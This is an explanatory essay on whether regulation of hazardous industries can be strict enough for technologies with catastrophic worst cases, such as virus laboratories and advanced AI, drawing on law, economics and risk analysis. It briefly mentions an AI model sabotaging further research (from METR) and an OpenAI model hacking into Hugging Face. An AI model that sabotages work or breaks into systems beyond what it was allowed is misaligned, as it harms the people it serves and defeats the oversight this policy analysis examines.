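# Can industrial regulation be strict enough for technologies with a catastrophic worst case?

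## How hazardous industries are regulated and what a catastrophic worst case changes

Hazardous industries are those whose accidents can kill or injure people, such as chemical manufacturing, mining, aviation and nuclear power. Governments regulate them to keep the harm at a level the public will accept while allowing the industry to operate. This has mostly worked. Factory boilers once exploded regularly and now rarely do, and fatal airline accidents have declined for decades. But regulators developed their methods in response to accidents that happen fairly often and kill tens or hundreds of people at a time. Nuclear reactors, then research on dangerous viruses, and now the most capable AI systems have raised fears of much larger disasters. For some of these technologies, the feared death toll is in the millions, and experts disagree about whether ordinary regulation can be strict enough.

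### The tools of regulation

A technical standard specifies how to build or run something, such as how thick the steel in a boiler must be. Licensing prohibits an activity until a public authority approves it, as with driving. In an inspection, an official checks a site in person, as a health inspector does in a restaurant kitchen. Liability lets an injured person sue afterwards, as a shopper might sue a shop after slipping on its wet floor. Compulsory insurance requires people to buy cover before they do something risky. Most countries require it of car owners so that a victim gets paid even if the driver at fault has no money. Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules, as the American film studios do with age ratings.

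Standards, licensing and inspection apply before anyone is harmed, while liability applies afterward. Insurance applies at both stages, since the owner pays the premium beforehand and the insurer pays the victim later.

Enforcing safety after harm occurs is much cheaper than inspecting everyone beforehand. The Harvard law professor Steven Shavell explains why in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), using the example of a restaurant sprinkler system that costs $2,000 and cuts the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of damage, so the sprinklers lower the expected damage from $4,000 to $1,000. If a regulator inspects every restaurant at $500 a visit, sprinklers and inspection together cost $2,500, still less than the $3,000 they save. Now suppose nobody inspects, but a restaurant that burns without sprinklers must pay for the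 damage. An owner without sprinklers would face an expected bill of $4,000, so he installs them. A court inquiry also costs $500, but only the 1% of restaurants that burn need one, so the average cost is $5 per restaurant.

The calculation assumes that the owner can pay the $100,000. If the owner can't, the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent, which is one reason few societies rely on liability alone. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine which approach is better: whether the authority or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, uses a formal model to argue for combining liability and regulation, because regulators know too little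 about the risk and firms can sometimes escape paying. Shavell also argues that obeying the regulations should not protect a firm from a lawsuit, since a court investigating one fire can examine far more than an inspector can at every restaurant.

### Learning from accidents

Most safety rules exist because something went wrong. Boilers blew up in American factories throughout the nineteenth century, and no state had a legal code for them. On 10 March 1905, an old backup boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and 58 people died. Massachusetts then set up a Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. According to its history *140 Years and Counting*, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers formed a boiler committee in 1911 and published a code in 1915, which most US states and Canadian provinces later wrote into law.

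In aviation, this sequence of accident, investigation and new rule is routine, but even there it can stall. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents and sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes the rules. The NTSB's final report, a year later, contained 75 findings and 50 recommendations, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* summarises the causes, which included a helicopter route that the FAA had placed close to the runway, and altitude instrument errors that the Army had not explained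 to its pilots.

Among its findings, the NTSB cited the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations, including one on ADS-B In, a system that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn a crew of a collision. The Senate passed a bill in December 2025. The House passed a different one in April 2026, after the NTSB (2026) had told House leaders that their bill, as introduced, would leave many of its recommendations undone. By July the two chambers had still not agreed. In September the board judged 11 of 33 FAA responses unacceptable, as Ryan reported in *NTSB* (2026) for the aviation site AVweb. Twenty months after 67 people died, the matter was still not settled, despite a thorough investigation and wide political support.

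Slow learning is tolerable for many hazards. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that rules usually lag behind a technology and then catch up. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road, for example, and cleaned them up later. Parson calls this pattern a success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly while the rules are catching up.

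### The catastrophic tail

Two imaginary activities have the same average death toll. A quarrying trade kills ten workers every year. A laboratory kills nobody in an ordinary year, but once in 100,000 years, on average, a virus escapes from it and kills a million people. A million deaths divided by 100,000 years is also ten a year.

| | Quarry | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
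| Deaths in a typical century | 1,000 | 0 |
| Chance that a century passes without a death | 0% | 99.9% |
| Deaths in the worst year | 10 | 1,000,000 |

An activity's catastrophic tail is the set of rare outcomes whose losses are so large that they dominate its total expected harm. The laboratory has such a tail, the possibility of an escape, and the quarry does not. People can estimate the quarry's danger by counting deaths there, but they would learn almost nothing about the laboratory's danger that way. If the true risk of an escape were a hundred times higher, at one per thousand years, the average toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, yet the laboratory would still have about a 90% chance of going a century without an accident.

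Real hazards mostly lie somewhere between the two. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) shows that deaths from earthquakes, floods, tornadoes and hurricanes follow a power law, p(x) = cx^d, where c and d are constants. If p(x) is the yearly number of events that kill at least x people, a d of −1 means that events ten times as deadly come a tenth as often, and every size of event adds equally to the average toll. If d is −0.7, they come a fifth as often. Each tenfold step up in size then adds twice as much as the step below, and about half the total comes from the very largest events, which hardly anyone alive has seen. Past records are a poor guide to such a distribution. For example, the Exxon Valdez spilled 257,000 barrels of oil in 1989, and the Deepwater Horizon well spilled 4.9 million in 2010.

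In laboratories, the cycle that produced the boiler code either never starts or starts only after a million deaths. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Wiener (2016) argues that this inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is. He also warns that precautions against one rare catastrophe can create the risk of another. Near misses provide some of the missing experience. Airlines and reactor operators track failures that hurt nobody, and Parson thinks this improves their understanding of worse ones. A laboratory can learn something about its procedures from a torn glove, but not how far an escaped virus would spread.

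Liability works much less well when the worst case is catastrophic, because no company could pay for a million deaths. Insurance works little better. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that insurers set premiums from past losses, which don't exist for this kind of catastrophe, and stay solvent because their customers do not all suffer losses at once, as they could in a catastrophe. Self-regulation is also weaker, because a laboratory that skimps on safety saves money every year and will almost certainly never have an accident as a result.

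Licensing, standards and inspection carry over best to technologies with a catastrophic worst case, because regulators can use them before anyone has died. An inspector can check the air filters and door seals of a laboratory that has never had an accident. The difficulty is in deciding beforehand which filters and seals are good enough. Boiler engineers could learn from a century of explosions, but the laboratory's regulators would have to rely on engineering analysis. If that analysis misses a route by which the virus can escape, the laboratory may pass every inspection under a rule that does not protect anyone.

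There is some evidence that this can work. Parson argues that in civil aviation and nuclear power, operators made up for imperfect knowledge of the risks by building in layers of redundant protection. It helped that there were few sites or highly standardised designs, that the organisations running them were technically competent, and that there was little political opposition to strict control. His comparison of nuclear power with coal is close to a real version of the quarry and the laboratory. By the estimates he uses, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 will have killed about 4,000 people in all, mostly through later cancers, while pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 in 2010 alone. But he also warns that a low death toll does not prove good management when the danger lies in rare events, and that a few decades may be too short to tell. A new kind of laboratory would also lack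 the long record of smaller failures that can be studied in aviation and nuclear power.

Precaution of this sort also needs lasting political support. Viscusi and Zeckhauser imagine that antiterrorism measures after the 2001 attacks reduced the chance of another attack on that scale within the decade from 10% to 5%. That would have been a major achievement, but nobody could have known it had happened. Politicians who fund such a measure have no visible result to show for it, and if they cut it instead, they will probably be out of office before anything goes wrong.

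### Products and research

Much of the testing that firms do before selling a product protects the buyer. Carmakers crash-test cars, toy companies look for parts that could choke a child, and drug companies run clinical trials. A product endangers few people while it is still in the workshop, so the point of sale is a sensible time to check it.

Research can be dangerous long before a product is sold. A virus under study can infect a technician or escape through a faulty seal, whether or not the laboratory meant to sell anything. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, makes the same point about AI. It lists three risks from a powerful model that is still inside the company: outsiders could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging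 further research. Withdrawing a model from public use ends the risk from customers, but someone could still steal the trained model from the company's servers. METR still considers tests before release necessary, but it also wants companies to forecast and test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before staff use a model widely, and to secure and monitor unreleased models.

Parson examines how society oversaw three kinds of research that some experts feared could themselves cause a catastrophe. The first, in the early 1970s, was recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one organism into another. The second was research at particle colliders in New York and near Geneva, which a few physicists thought might set off a process that destroyed the Earth. The third was a set of experiments to make highly lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals. In all three cases, knowledge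 was very poor and experts could not agree whether the danger was real. But control was unusually strong. Public agencies funded most of the work and could attach conditions, the researchers formed a small and well-connected community, and in the two biological cases they or their funders called a temporary halt.

The gene-splicing and collider work went ahead after review, and nothing terrible happened. Parson does not take this as proof that the reviews were sound. He writes that, with so little knowledge, they may have been closer to a ritual, and humanity may have been lucky. The strongest means of control in his account is public funding, which companies that pay for their own experiments do not need, though he expects public agencies' decisions to influence private researchers too.

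The influenza experiments are also dual-use research, meaning that their results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Knowing which mutations let a bird virus spread between mammals may help health agencies spot a dangerous strain early, but it may also help someone who wants to make one. Better door seals do little about this risk, because the harm can come from a published paper as well as from a leak.

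Existing law regulates materials and equipment much more than research. In *Concluding Observations*, Harris finds nuclear technology easier to govern than biological or information technology. It needs a few rare materials, such as highly enriched uranium, and governments have controlled it from the start. Biology is harder to govern. Exporting countries control more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment, all of which have ordinary civilian uses in laboratories around the world. Information technology is the hardest, since most cyber weapons require no special materials or facilities. When Harris wrote, only Israel and Denmark had laws requiring advance approval for certain kinds of dual-use biological research, and her survey lists no equivalent oversight of nuclear or computing research.

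### The Collingridge dilemma

If accidents come too late to learn from, it makes sense to regulate early, but this is hard. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why in 1980, and the problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society could still change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people have built businesses, habits and infrastructure around it, and in his words "control has become costly and slow".

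Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect this remedy. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and favoured many small steps that the people affected could criticise and reverse. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people would gain real influence. A more basic problem for technologies with a catastrophic worst case is that trial and error works well only if the errors are survivable, and the laboratory's first large error would kill a million people.

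The dilemma is weaker for some technologies than for others. Parson points out that a new technology often does harm in familiar ways, such as through smoke or toxic waste whose effects chemists already understand, and regulators can then act early with some confidence. They struggle when the technology causes harm in a new way, when the harm depends on how people choose to use it, or when the technology is so loosely defined that nobody can say what a rule should cover. He puts synthetic biology and artificial intelligence in this last group.

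For such cases, Parson would have governments impose controls, sometimes on the research itself, before they know exactly which ones they need, and stay ready to loosen or tighten them as evidence comes in. Technical agencies would also get more say over what the rules cover, because legislatures move too slowly to keep updating their scope. Parson acknowledges two drawbacks. Some authority would pass from elected bodies to experts, and firms would face restrictions on work that nobody had yet shown to be dangerous.

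## The argument that ordinary regulation cannot be strict enough

Parson's adjustable rules are still a form of regulation, and some critics think no amount of adjustment would be enough if the worst case is bad enough. Their full argument has five premises:

1. Society cannot learn by trial and error from an accident it may not survive.
2. The accident rate would have to be so low that nobody could demonstrate it.
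3. The loss would be larger than any firm can pay.
4. Commercial and political pressure loosens the rules over time.
5. A single actor outside the rules is enough to cause the disaster.

Critics of ordinary regulation argue by elimination. If waiting for an accident is too dangerous, governments can demand proof of safety beforehand. If nobody can supply that proof, governments can make firms pay for any harm and hope that this keeps them careful. The critics reject all three options, and add that even a rule that starts out strict enough will weaken or fail to cover someone. What should replace ordinary regulation is a separate question. One alternative is public ownership, which the United States adopted for its most dangerous atomic work in 1946.

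### Survivable and irreversible disasters

Only the premise about trial and error depends on the disaster being irreversible. Chernobyl and the Deepwater Horizon spill were catastrophes, but investigators could study them afterwards. If a virus killed a million people, governments could still close the laboratory and rewrite the rules. A smaller disaster might also come first. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, says the head of one AI company told him that governments would not step in until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". Gardels writes in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that this executive saw such a disaster as the best case, because otherwise a much bigger and perhaps irreversible one would come later.

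The premises about proof and payment apply to any very large loss. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). One aircraft flying nonstop would need about 114,000 years to log that many hours, so engineers have to rely heavily on calculation. Viscusi and Zeckhauser value the prevention of one expected death at about $9 million. At that value, a million deaths would cost $9 trillion, or 450 times the $20 billion fund that BP set up after Deepwater Horizon. Extinction would also leave nobody to sue or to collect a fine, such as the 10% of annual revenue that Russell suggested for developers whose AI systems broke certain rules (Fortune, 2023).

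Commercial and political pressure affects ordinary hazards too. Russell's example is the 737 Max, which he says Boeing rushed to market by bypassing airworthiness certification. Two crashes killed 346 people and the total cost reached about $80 billion, according to *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of a question session he gave. Aviation authorities then grounded the aircraft, but an irreversible disaster would leave no chance to correct the mistake.

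In AI, much of the pressure comes from competition. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* that Russell believes the heads of the main companies would like to stop, but that investors would remove anyone who did so alone. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) describes the same pressure between countries, where politicians treat safety rules as a handicap in a race. But rivalry does not always prevent careful regulation. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) reports that the engineer Chauncey Starr developed the first formal methods for judging nuclear risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union.

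Whether one actor outside the rules is enough to defeat their purpose depends mainly on how far the harm spreads. A badly run mine mostly kills its own miners, so a country with strict mining laws loses little if its neighbour has none, but a virus that escapes in the neighbouring country can cross the border.

### Russell's comparison with nuclear power

In a late 2025 interview with Whitworth in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell reasoned that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, they should accept an extinction risk of only one in 100 million to one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

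His figures vary. According to Koch's column *Germansplaining*, he put the risk of a meltdown at one in a million in a talk in Munich and said that AI was off by a factor of 10 million. In an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), he said the acceptable level for extinction was presumably zero. A limit of zero would forbid anything with a conceivable route to extinction, and no developer could prove that it had met it.

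Russell's nuclear figure of one meltdown in ten million years of operation is an engineering target, and real reactors have melted down far more often. The target is also stricter than some official limits, although those limits are for deaths rather than meltdowns. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

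Whitworth lists AI risk estimates of 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but gives no time period for any of them. Amodei's estimate was for catastrophic harm to humanity, which is broader than extinction. Dividing 10% by one in 100 million gives 10 million, the factor in Koch's column. But 10% is the chance that something ever happens, while one in 100 million is a chance per year, so the factor is meaningless without knowing how many years the 10% covers.

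*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years means a yearly risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. The table below gives yearly risks for other estimates and periods, calculated the same way.

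| Total risk | Period | Risk per year | Times over 1 in 100 million | Times over 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10% | 100 years | 0.105% | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 25% | 10 years | 2.8% | 2.8 million | 28 million |
| 25% | 100 years | 0.29% | 290,000 | 2.9 million |

Russell's "100,000 to a million" is right if the 10% risk is spread over a century. If it falls within the next decade, the gap between the risk and his limits is ten times larger. Even if Hubinger's 10% is a thousand times too high, the yearly risk over that decade is still about one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times the looser limit.

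The estimates could be wrong by more than that, though. Engineers get the nuclear figure from probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of a system's parts to calculate the probability of an accident. Nobody can yet do this for AI. Stellar Moments explains that researchers don't understand how large language models work and that malicious users, unlike earthquakes, deliberately search for weaknesses. Risk analysts also multiply the probability of a hazard by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects more fundamentally that "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard. Russell's comparison is good evidence that some AI companies are doing work their own leaders consider far more dangerous than a nuclear regulator would allow, but poor evidence of how dangerous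 that work is.

It is also unclear why extinction should be only ten to a hundred times less likely than a meltdown. The world has about 8 billion people, two million times Chernobyl's estimated death toll of 4,000. If a one in ten million annual chance of another Chernobyl is acceptable, an annual extinction risk of one in 20 trillion would give the same expected number of deaths. Russell's looser limit is nearer to a natural background risk, and Koch's column likens it to the danger from an asteroid.

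AI companies mostly set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they take extra precautions, rather than such numerical limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found one developer whose framework had no explicit risk tolerance. Russell says companies object that they would not know how to comply with a numerical limit. He compares them to an airline industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers, then tells the regulator that it can't guarantee anything because it doesn't know how the birds work.

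### Many sites and one careless one

A nuclear safety target applies to each reactor, but a limit on extinction risk would have to cover the whole world, so each developer would get only a share of it. The same problem arises with smaller disasters. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting a deadly virus escape. Over 30 years they operate for 300 laboratory-years in total, so the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3%, compared with 0.3% for a single laboratory. With a hundred such laboratories, it would be 26%. To keep the combined risk from ten laboratories below 0.1% over 30 years, each would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 300,000.

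Suppose that one of the ten laboratories is outside the rules and has a yearly risk of 1 in 100. The chance of an escape within 30 years rises from 3% to 28%. Making the other nine perfectly safe would lower it only to 26%.

These calculations assume that the laboratories fail independently. If all ten bought the same defective filter, several escapes might happen together, and the chance of at least one escape would be somewhat lower with each laboratory's risk unchanged.

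### Viscusi and Zeckhauser's objection

Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that different kinds of catastrophe need different remedies. There is nobody to sue for a natural disaster, so they recommend warnings, building codes and insurance. For disasters that people cause, the remedy depends on who is harmed. In what they call an external catastrophe, one group imposes the risk on another, as BP did with its oil spill. In a commons catastrophe, a group harms itself, as with climate change.

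Commons catastrophes are easiest to prevent when everyone is in a similar position. Farmers whose sheep are overgrazing a shared pasture can agree on the same quota for each farm. Viscusi and Zeckhauser contrast them with two chemical companies that are poisoning a lake they both depend on. The older, larger company proposes that both cut their toxic discharges by 20%. The newer, fast-growing company wants the older one to cut by 40% and to be exempt from cuts itself until both have discharged the same total amount into the lake. Both positions are reasonable, and the lake may become unusable before the companies agree.

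For an external catastrophe with one identifiable company in charge, they would make that company liable for all the damage and tax it for the risk it could not pay for. An unequal commons needs an agreement, and they consider a climate agreement between the United States and China almost impossible to reach. They do not discuss AI or laboratory leaks, but their categories fit both. A leak is an external catastrophe with one responsible laboratory. The AI race Russell describes is closer to an unequal commons, since the developers would die along with everyone else and no company or country wants to stop first. Evidence that regulation fails in one of these cases may therefore be only weak evidence that it fails in the other.

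They also think that eliminating the source of a catastrophe, such as by banning deepwater drilling, is often a mistake. But they accept much of the critics' argument. They agree that liability fails for the largest losses, and add that regulators earn less than industry engineers and sometimes serve the industry instead of the public (regulatory capture). Most of their remedies would also work only if enough people survived to use them. They say that insurance would probably be irrelevant if an asteroid threatened to wipe out most of humanity.

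### The victims of strict rules

Strict rules can cause deaths, because people go without whatever the rules delay or prevent. Some supporters of nuclear power say this happened when tight regulation of reactors kept coal plants running.

Suppose a new rule cuts the yearly chance that a pathogen escapes from a laboratory and kills a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The rule saves an average of 90 lives a year. If it also delays by one year a vaccine that would save 10,000 lives annually, it will take 111 years to make up for the delay. But if an escape would kill all 8 billion people, the same rule saves an average of 720,000 lives a year and makes up for the delay in five days.

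This objection is therefore much weaker against rules that prevent extinction, if the probabilities are right. If the risk of extinction was only one in a billion per year, a rule that cut it to one in ten billion would save about seven lives a year and take nearly 1,400 years to justify the delay. People who agree about the value of human life can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure.

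In AI policy the same objection is usually about innovation. Abiri quotes US Vice President Vance's warning in 2025 that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. However, much of the research concerns environmental rules, which mostly required firms to make a cleaner version of the same product. A requirement to prove an extinction risk below one in 100 million could stop a company's work altogether. Russell argues more convincingly that many of the promised benefits do not need AI that matches humans at everything. He told Handelsblatt that perhaps the most important AI result of recent years was a set of specialised models that predict how proteins fold. A rule that applied only to the most dangerous systems could exempt such models.

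### Evidence that would bear on each premise

To find out whether society can learn in time, investigators could check whether large accidents have the same causes as the smaller ones before them. Gardels describes a smaller accident, in which an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Trial and error is still useful if the fixes for break-ins like this would also prevent something much worse, but not if the worst failures happen in ways that small incidents never reveal.

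The premise about proof is easiest to test in industries with a long history, where engineers' calculated accident rates can be compared with the actual rates. Calculations that were off by a factor of two or three would still be usable, but a hundredfold error would make them nearly worthless as proof of safety. For AI, it would already be progress if separate teams assessing the same system arrived at similar numbers.

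Comparing a loss in the trillions with a firm's assets and insurance shows whether the firm could pay for it. It is less clear how much being unable to pay changes what firms do. Researchers could study this by comparing the safety records of rich and poor firms in the same business.

The best evidence for the premise about pressure would come from long periods without a serious accident. Fewer inspections, smaller fines and more exemptions during such a period would support the premise only if safety also got worse, because the original rules may have been stricter than necessary.

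The danger from people whom a regulation doesn't cover depends on how many of them could cause the disaster and how quickly others could gain the ability to do so. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which suggests that rules in one country would not contain a dangerous ability for long. Nuclear weapons are easier to contain because they require rare materials.

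## How regulators weigh rare catastrophes against costs

A simple cost-benefit analysis might compare the lives a laboratory rule saves with the lives lost because the rule delays a vaccine. American agencies have had to do cost-benefit analyses for their most expensive rules since 1981. The method works well for hazards like car crashes, because an agency can look up how often they happen. When an activity has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, the result can depend almost entirely on that chance, which nobody has measured.

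### The steps of the analysis

The agency first estimates how much harm the rule would prevent, such as the number of deaths per year, and then converts that harm into money. For deaths it uses the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The Department of Transportation currently uses this figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), and updates it for prices and incomes. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million.

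Next, the agency discounts future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. A benefit of $1 billion a century from now is worth $138 million today at a discount rate of 2% a year, $52 million at 3% and only about $1.2 million at 7%. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced the old rates of 3% and 7% with a single rate of 2%, according to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. It did so by revising Circular A-4, the government's manual for these analyses. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version of the circular, according to the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025).

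Finally, the agency compares the benefits with the costs. It must send its assessment to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) if the rule is "significant", a category that includes any rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Most agencies need OIRA's approval before they can publish a rule (Stuessy, 2025). In 2025, Executive Order 14215 extended this review to historically independent agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) describes how those agencies should comply.

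### A probability that decides the result

A hypothetical rule would make every laboratory studying dangerous viruses install a second set of airlocks, at a total cost of $500 million a year. It would save one laboratory worker a year from a fatal infection, a benefit worth $14.2 million. It would also remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a virus escapes and kills a million people. Preventing those deaths, an average of 100 a year, is worth $1.42 billion. The costs and benefits fall in the same year, so discounting makes no difference. The table shows how the comparison changes if the chance of an escape is ten times higher or lower.

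| Yearly chance of an escape | Average deaths prevented per year, including the worker | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,001 | $14.2 billion | $500 million | Adopt |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 | $1.43 billion | $500 million | Adopt |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 | $156 million | $500 million | Reject |

If the probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the catastrophe accounts for 99% of the rule's benefit. The rule breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 29,000, so careful analysts will give opposite advice if their estimates fall on opposite sides of that number.

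An agency can sometimes decide on a rule without an exact probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, recommends comparing the cost with the whole range of possible benefits. His *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The agency should adopt it, even if nobody knows which part of the range is most likely. The same reasoning would settle the airlock rule if the chance of an escape were certainly above 1 in 20,000, but not if it might be as low as 1 in a million.

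The size of the loss is also disputed for the very worst disasters. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that adding up the value of a statistical life for everyone alive would understate the cost of extinction, because it leaves out future generations. Even that sum is about $114,000 trillion, for 8 billion people at $14.2 million each. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, reports that the judge Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" was $600 trillion. Removing a one in a billion chance of extinction is worth $114 million on the first estimate and $600,000 on the second.

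A program with a tiny chance of preventing extinction can look better than one that will almost certainly save thousands of people. Phillips-Robins worries that anyone could then stop a project, such as a particle collider, merely by suggesting that it might destroy the world. But he also shows that this reasoning is hard to reject. Most people would prefer a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. They would probably then accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people, and after enough of these trades the chance of saving anyone is tiny.

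His answer is to be more sceptical of bigger claims. A claim that a policy will save ten lives is plausible, but a claim that it will save billions is probably mistaken. He would also require agencies to make a convincing case in words whenever their numbers rely on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. This is a good defence against invented dangers, but it could also lead an agency to dismiss a real one, because a warning of extinction is an extraordinary claim even when it is correct.

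### The dismal theorem

The airlock example has a single disaster of known size, but many hazards could cause losses of almost any size. Suppose a $1 billion loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, and each tenfold larger loss is a fifth as likely. The $1 billion loss adds $10 million to the expected yearly loss, the $10 billion loss adds $20 million, the $100 billion loss adds $40 million, and so on. If there is no largest loss, the expected yearly loss is infinite. If each tenfold larger loss were only a hundredth as likely, each would add less than the one before, and the total would be about $11 million.

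The economist Martin Weitzman proved a more general result of this kind, called the dismal theorem. Its key condition is a fat-tailed distribution of losses, in which the probability of larger losses falls more slowly than exponentially. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman argues that inexperience itself makes tails fat. People have seen too few extreme events to know how bad they can get, so a careful analyst has to leave some probability for outcomes far worse than any on record.

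Weitzman also measured losses in welfare instead of money. Losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one, so the harm rises steeply as a society gets close to losing everything. If the harm rises faster than the probability falls as losses get larger, the expected loss is infinite, and society should apparently give up almost all its income to reduce the risk.

His main example was climate change. Using 22 scientific studies, he guessed that a doubling of greenhouse gases had about a 5% chance of eventually warming the world by more than 10°C, though he called such estimates "wildly uncertain". Phillips-Robins starts from a lower range, in which a doubling of carbon dioxide has a 5% chance of causing more than 5°C of warming. Scientists do not know whether the tail of the distribution is thin, which would leave little chance of more than about 6°C, or fat, which would put the chance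 of more than 10°C above 1%.

The main reply to Weitzman is that losses have a limit. Nordhaus, another climate economist, points out that an infinite expected loss requires unlimited exposure as well as a fat tail. Phillips-Robins argues that extinction sets the limit, and that it cannot be infinitely bad because people accept small risks of death to get other things they want. Weitzman himself limited losses to keep his model's results finite, using a figure like the value of a statistical life, but for the survival of civilisation.

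The answer then depends on where the limit is. If the largest possible loss in the numerical example is $100 trillion, the expected loss is $630 million a year. If it is $100,000 trillion, which is close to the total value of everyone's statistical lives, the expected loss is $5.1 billion a year. The theorem therefore does little to justify unlimited spending, but it is a good reason to count the largest losses even though they are unlikely. According to Phillips-Robins, some of the models behind the US government's estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide left them out as of 2022.

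### Maximin, precaution and risk ceilings

If nobody knows the probabilities, a regulator could use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who follows maximin would choose B.

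Phillips-Robins doubts that regulators ever face real uncertainty, where no probability can be assigned. Following the economist Milton Friedman, he argues that anyone who crosses a road is acting on some estimate of the danger, and so is a regulator who decides to do nothing. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices that imply probabilities, but this does not mean that the dogs never face real uncertainty. Both points can be true, because a regulator has to act as if some probability were right, whether or not it is a good estimate.

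Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, with some exceptions. In his 2024 essay, he says that when probabilities are unknown it makes most sense under three conditions:

- One option's worst case is much worse than the other's.
- Neither option offers far greater gains.
- Choosing the safer option does not mean giving up a great deal.

In one example, a technology would bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it, because maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. A society facing many possible catastrophes could also spend so much on preventing a few of them that it had nothing left for less severe but much more likely disasters.

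Sunstein thinks eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in health and wealth, so a ban on all AI would not meet his conditions. A ban on only the most dangerous systems would come closer to meeting them, especially if Russell is right that specialised models can provide many of the benefits. Sunstein does accept strong protective measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting for more evidence would be unwise.

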